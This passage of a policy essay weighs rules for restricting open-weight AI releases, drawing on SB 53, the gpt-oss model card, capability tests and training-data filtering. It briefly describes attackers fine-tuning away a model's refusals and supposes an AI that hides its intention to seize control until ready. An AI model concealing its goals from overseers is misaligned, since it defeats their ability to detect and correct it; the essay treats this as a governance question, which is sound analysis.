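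The objection that matters most for open release comes from Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*. They ask who is supposed to apply the floor. Suppose a chemical gives each person a 1 in a million chance of death, and towns of 10,000 people judge it separately. Each town faces a 1% chance of one death and might ignore it. Across 500 such towns, the chance that somebody dies is over 99%. Nobody should treat a near-certain death as negligible, so the floor would have to apply to the whole population. But a regulator would then have to include future generations and every other chemical it might approve when adding up the risk. Nobody can do that calculation, and the floor was supposed to make it unnecessary.

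Grouping the releases has a similar drawback. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies the idea to seat belts. The lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, so the decision to wear a belt on one drive makes most sense as part of a general commitment to wearing one. Governments could likewise judge all open releases together, which would catch the ten small steps. But they would then have to judge all biology books, journals and courses together too, and a century of those may well have added more than 0.1 points to the yearly risk. If so, biology teaching would lose its exemption and could be justified only by its benefits, so the floor would not settle either case.

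Other ways of setting the floor do worse. One proposal ignores any man-made risk that is no more probable than its natural equivalent. Lundgren and Stefánsson reject it because some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious. Two pandemics since 1918 have killed tens of millions of people, which suggests a natural rate of roughly 2% a year. Under this proposal, a release could add up to 2 percentage points to the annual risk of such a pandemic and still be ignored. At 30 million deaths per pandemic, that is up to 600,000 expected deaths a year.

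Lundgren and Stefánsson also describe a choice between two playground paints, identical except that one might cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the floor, the rule treats the paints as equally good, although one is plainly better. A developer whose risk is below the floor would have no reason to take even a free precaution. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude improbable outcomes stop caring how bad those outcomes are. A 0.05-point chance of 1,000 deaths and the same chance of a billion both count as zero, so applying the rule dismisses the tail-risk argument without answering it.

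The idea of ignoring risks below a probability floor still has defenders. Two risk researchers, Aven and Seif, consider the floor useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, would ignore events that are too abnormal rather than too improbable. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* separates low objective chances from low probabilities that reflect uncertainty about how the world is, and considers a floor for the second kind. Estimates of Δp are of the second kind, but treating them as zero would make ignorance about a model a reason to release it.

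A probability floor below which risks are ignored would not exempt any release that people actually argue about if it were low enough to leave aviation rules intact. Aviation regulators act on failures with a 1 in a billion chance per flight hour, and Greenblatt's estimate for open-weight models is far higher. A floor may still be the right answer to Pascal's mugger.

### Exempting public information

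The substitution principle already has a counterpart in law. California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, gives the definition of catastrophic risk that the law relies on. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

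- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A California State Assembly analysis gives the same wording. A foundation model here means a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data, so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that an earlier one would reveal the same information.

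SB 53 uses this definition to require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report their assessments when they deploy a new model. It does not ban releases, but its duties cover open release because making a model available for copying or modification counts as deploying it.

The exemption would draw the line by restricting a release only if the model gave dangerous help that books and websites did not. Textbooks and search engines would not be restricted. But the exemption concerns information, and much of what a model adds may be teaching. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with both models and the web answered about three times as many questions correctly as novices with only the web. Some of that gain must have come from finding, combining and correcting facts that were already public.

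Much therefore depends on "substantially similar", which the law's definitions do not explain. A broad reading exempts a plan assembled from a thousand published papers, because each fact in it is public. A narrow reading might not exempt even a clear explanation of a textbook page, because no website puts it that way. Judge Warren had to settle the same question about the hydrogen bomb article, and he decided that an assembled account could be more dangerous than its scattered sources. Someone who checks an answer one fact at a time divides the risk into pieces and would miss the danger added by assembling them.

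The exemption also can't help an editor decide whether to publish a dangerous paper. The paper doesn't qualify because its findings aren't public yet, but once it is published, anyone may repeat them. As models write a larger share of the web, it will also become harder to establish that a page comes from "a source other than a foundation model".

The computing threshold leaves another gap. The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation. Open-weight models often fit that description, because the best of them trail the best closed models by several months.

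### Comparing with models already released

When OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion in August 2025, it used the opposite baseline, comparing the larger model with the open-weight models people could already download. The two were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since 2019.

OpenAI also had an absolute test, the "High" capability level in its safety policy. In biology, High means giving novices enough extra help to create known biological threats. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model did not reach this level in biology, hacking or AI research. OpenAI then concluded that an attacker could not raise the model to High by training it further, and that publication would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

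The evidence comes from Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They played the part of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. This was a much better test than questioning the published model. On one biology test the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, which would reveal nothing about a copy with the refusals removed. Hundreds of such copies of gpt-oss have since appeared, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

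In biology, the modified versions beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by a single point on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. On SecureBio's tests, the modified versions scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1. They remained well below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier.

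Two choices in the comparison biased the results in opposite directions. The team did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so it underestimated that baseline and made gpt-oss look more dangerous. But for the closed baseline it used a version of o3 that never refuses, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by evading safeguards. Real attackers get less than that, so this choice made gpt-oss look safer.

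Özcan and colleagues call the approach "a moving target". Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the limit rises as models improve. Suppose experts score 60 on a test and the best open-weight model scores 30. If each new model may beat the previous best by five points, the sixth release can reach expert level without any release breaking the rule. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests, so companies that do no testing can raise the baseline too.

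The moving baseline is still the right one for measuring what a single release adds. If nine equivalent models are already public, withholding a tenth protects nobody. Measured against a fixed baseline, such as the web without AI, the tenth model would seem responsible for a danger that the first nine had created. But a fixed baseline is better for a government that wants to know what the whole series has done, and SB 53 comes close to using one by leaving other AI models out of the comparison.

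OpenAI's absolute test deals with part of the problem. Each model in a series of small advances could pass the comparison, but the absolute test would still stop the series at the model that reached High. The comparison only shows whether a model below that limit adds much.

### Naming a dangerous capability

The threshold version of the tail-risk argument already draws a line, though its supporters put it in different places. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt puts it well above the ability to help novices. He thinks open release will probably become harmful once models can make AI research progress perhaps 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He thinks models that greatly speed up research on new biological weapons would probably cross the line too, but he is less certain about them.

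He can set the line so high only because he counts a lower risk of AI takeover among the benefits of open weights. Someone who agrees with him about the risk of bioterrorism and about what each model can do, but thinks a takeover very unlikely, should therefore draw the line lower, at help for novices.

The mandatory testing Anthropic wants would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. It would have to apply worldwide, including in China, where Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible. The proposal only partly establishes a stopping point because it doesn't set a pass mark, and without one a test produces information but doesn't block any release.

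*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access. Most models could stay open. For a frontier model above a set threshold, developers would either let only verified researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank and other medical databases vet their users, or let people use the model in a controlled environment without the weights. The paper leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes and acknowledges that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any open tier.

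Verified downloads are the weakest part of this plan, because a single leak defeats them. Meta lost control of its first LLaMA model through a leak in 2023. The standard of proof is also open to the charge of proving too much. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated, which no author has ever had to show for a virology textbook. To avoid the charge, the tiers must shift the burden of proof to the developer only after a test shows that the model has the dangerous capability.

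With that order, a rule based on a named capability meets the requirements better than the others. It allows textbooks, because a textbook cannot correct a reader's mistakes. A capability is also harder than a probability to split into parts that each pass the rule, since ten models that each fail to guide a novice usually fail together too. The exception is when each model covers a different step, so testers should give the novice every tool that an attacker could combine with the new model.

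The exact cut-off will always be somewhat arbitrary, as it is with speed limits. Lundgren and Stefánsson quote Peterson, who asked why anyone should ignore a risk of 1 in a million but not one very slightly larger. The same question applies to a model that scores one point below the limit. The arbitrariness matters less here because the rule does not treat the risk below the line as zero, and developers can still weigh Δp × L against B for models that pass.

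Developers also disagree about which models have the capability. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as potentially dangerous while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that did better on general benchmarks. General benchmarks are weak evidence of a model's ability in biology, so the comparison does not show that DeepSeek's model was dangerous, only that a company's private threshold restrains no other company.

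### Asking for confident evidence

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that any restriction should require evidence that meets "a minimum threshold of confidence". Its examples of restrictions that meet this standard include court judgments against makers of piracy software and export controls on hacking tools. These cover technology that was designed for unlawful use or has no other plausible use. The commentary warns that rules exempting cheap models abruptly expose open developers near the frontier to liability they cannot assess.

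The rule does not restrict textbooks or search engines. How it treats a dangerous model depends on what counts as evidence, which the commentary does not specify. If a laboratory trial or capability test is enough, the rule amounts to a restriction on a named capability with a high standard of proof. If only real attacks count, a model can be restricted only after the harm has occurred.

Hong and colleagues' trial shows how much it can matter who bears the burden of proof. Their combined analysis gave an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 for the factor by which mid-2025 AI models multiplied novices' success. Suppose a government would not accept a doubling. If critics must prove harm, the models pass easily, because they fail only if the whole interval lies above 2. If developers must prove safety, the same models fail, because the interval does not lie entirely below 2.

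Small trials make this worse. This trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on its main measure. If release could be restricted only after a statistically significant result, a model that doubled those odds would pass about two times in three. That rule would give a developer that wanted to publish a reason to run small trials, whereas a requirement to prove safety would give it a reason to pay for large ones.

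*Beyond the Binary* takes the opposite view from AI Frontiers and warns that the absence of catastrophic misuse is not evidence of safety. Neither default suits every model. It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on critics while a model is similar to those already public, because experience with those models is some evidence about the new one. That experience is much weaker evidence about a model far more capable than they are.

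### Waiting for a first small incident

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander argues that opponents of open weights should wait to campaign for restrictions. He describes himself as neutral and doubts that open release will be sustainable in the long run. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after the first "foreshock", a small version of the disaster to come. He therefore thinks an early campaign would use up political influence and fail, while a small incident would bring restrictions anyway.

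He limits the argument to harms that start small. An AI system planning to take control would hide its intentions until it was ready, so he thinks people have to prepare in advance. Criminal hacking would cause billions of dollars of damage before it threatened society, which gives governments time to act. For biological attacks he relies on the record of past attempts, in which the median number of deaths is zero. AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and he expects a government to panic as soon as an AI-assisted attack killed two people.

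Alexander gives the main objection himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the twofold and the thousandfold stage. The chance of getting no warning is roughly

e^(−r × T)

where r is the number of recognisable AI-assisted attempts a year and T is the length of the interval in years. Going from 2 to 1,000 takes about nine doublings. If each took four months, the interval would last three years. With one attempt every two years, the chance of no warning would be about 22%. If investigators recognised only half of the attempts as AI-assisted, it would be about 47%. These inputs are invented, but they show that a warning is far from certain even over three years.

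Alexander replies that AI will probably increase the number of attempts along with their deadliness, and that hacking alone will alarm people in time. The first reply is plausible, but it means the warning becomes more reliable only as the danger grows. The second assumes that a cyberattack would prompt restrictions on models that help with biology. Alexander lists the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face among the events that make the public react, but US officials exempted open-weight models from their testing programme weeks later. The attacking models were closed, so this is a weak test of his prediction.

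Delay after the warning is another problem. Suppose attackers' effectiveness doubles every four months and a government takes six months to act. By then the best published models would make attackers almost six times as effective as they were without AI, up from twice at the time of the warning, and nobody could recall the copies.

As a principle, a ban after the first incident also proves too much, because it would apply to search engines and library books, which attackers have surely used. The rule would have to cover only incidents in which the tool made the difference, and establishing that requires the same evidence about uplift that the other rules need. Alexander predicts a panicked ban after two deaths but does not claim that it would be justified.

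### Removing the dangerous part

A developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data and then publish the model. This resembles the US biosecurity board's 2011 advice to publish the bird flu papers without the details.

OpenAI tried a mild version with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biological material and cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. The two did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had no substantial effect. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains.

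In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered the dangerous material far more thoroughly from the training data of smaller models. Those models resisted later attempts to teach them what had been removed much better than models with safeguards added after training, and they did not noticeably lose other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with the question. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore look up some of what it had not learned. That would bring it closer to an ordinary reader with a library, which is the baseline that critics consider acceptable.

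Greenblatt also expects that would-be terrorists could train the model on the missing data, so he guessed that filtering would cut the risk only twofold or threefold. One commenter on his essay noted that filtering small models costs developers less, since customers who care about biology mostly use large ones. Filtering the strongest models loses the developer sales and deprives medical researchers of a useful assistant.

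Filtering training data also works much better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and keep the rest of science. Skill at finding software flaws grows out of skill at programming, and defenders need the same skill to repair the flaws. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find such flaws.

The charge also applies to this rule. Much of what a filter removes is ordinary virology, including papers and textbooks that any university library holds. If the text were too dangerous to distribute, libraries would have to remove it too. Supporters have to reply that a model can also teach the material, as a tutor would, and capability tests are the way to check that. Filtering is then a way to keep a model under a limit that has to be set separately.

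### The rules applied to five cases

The table treats each rule as a condition for publishing, which is stricter than California's legislators or Alexander intended. The contested paper is one of the 2011 bird flu papers. The current open-weight model is GLM-5.3, whose published assessments by CAISI and Anthropic concern hacking. The last column is a hypothetical open model that reliably enables novices to build a working weapon.

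| Rule | Virology textbook | Search engine | Contested pathogen paper | GLM-5.3 | Model that takes novices to a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore less than 0.1 points of yearly risk per release | Allows | Allows | Probably allows | Probably allows | May restrict the first but allow later ones |
| Exempt public information | Allows | Allows | Restricts until it is public | Allows explanations, but not attacks it carries out itself | Restricts on a narrow reading of "similar" |
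| Compare with the best already released | Allows | Restricts the first one | Restricts | Probably restricts | Restricts the first, allows its equals |
| Name a capability | Allows | Allows | Allows | Depends on the cut-off for hacking | Restricts if the test detects it |
| Require confident evidence | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Restricts only if test results count |
| Wait for an incident | Allows, unless an attacker used one | Allows, unless an attacker used one | Allows | Allows for now | Allows until the first attack |
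| Remove dangerous data | Cuts chapters | Removes pages | Cuts details | Allows, with little effect on hacking | Allows without the skill, if the removal lasts |

The rules mostly give the same result for textbooks and differ most on GLM-5.3. A strict comparison with already released models would probably have blocked its release, because it far outscored its predecessor at developing software attacks. A rule that requires confident evidence of catastrophe would not have. A rule based on a named capability can't settle the case until someone decides how much hacking skill is too much. A sensible limit might allow a model that can take over a small, undefended network but not one that can defeat a hospital's security team.

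Only a line drawn at a named capability clearly exempts textbooks and search engines, catches the last model before anyone uses it, and does not depend on how many releases the danger is spread across. This works only if somebody sets the pass mark before seeing the results. The mark also has to specify who bears the burden of proof, since the mid-2025 models could pass or fail on the same data. A developer that sets the mark alone can choose one that its own model will pass, and a competitor can ignore it. AI Frontiers and Anthropic both accept outside testing before release, so they could start from an agreed test and argue about the mark.
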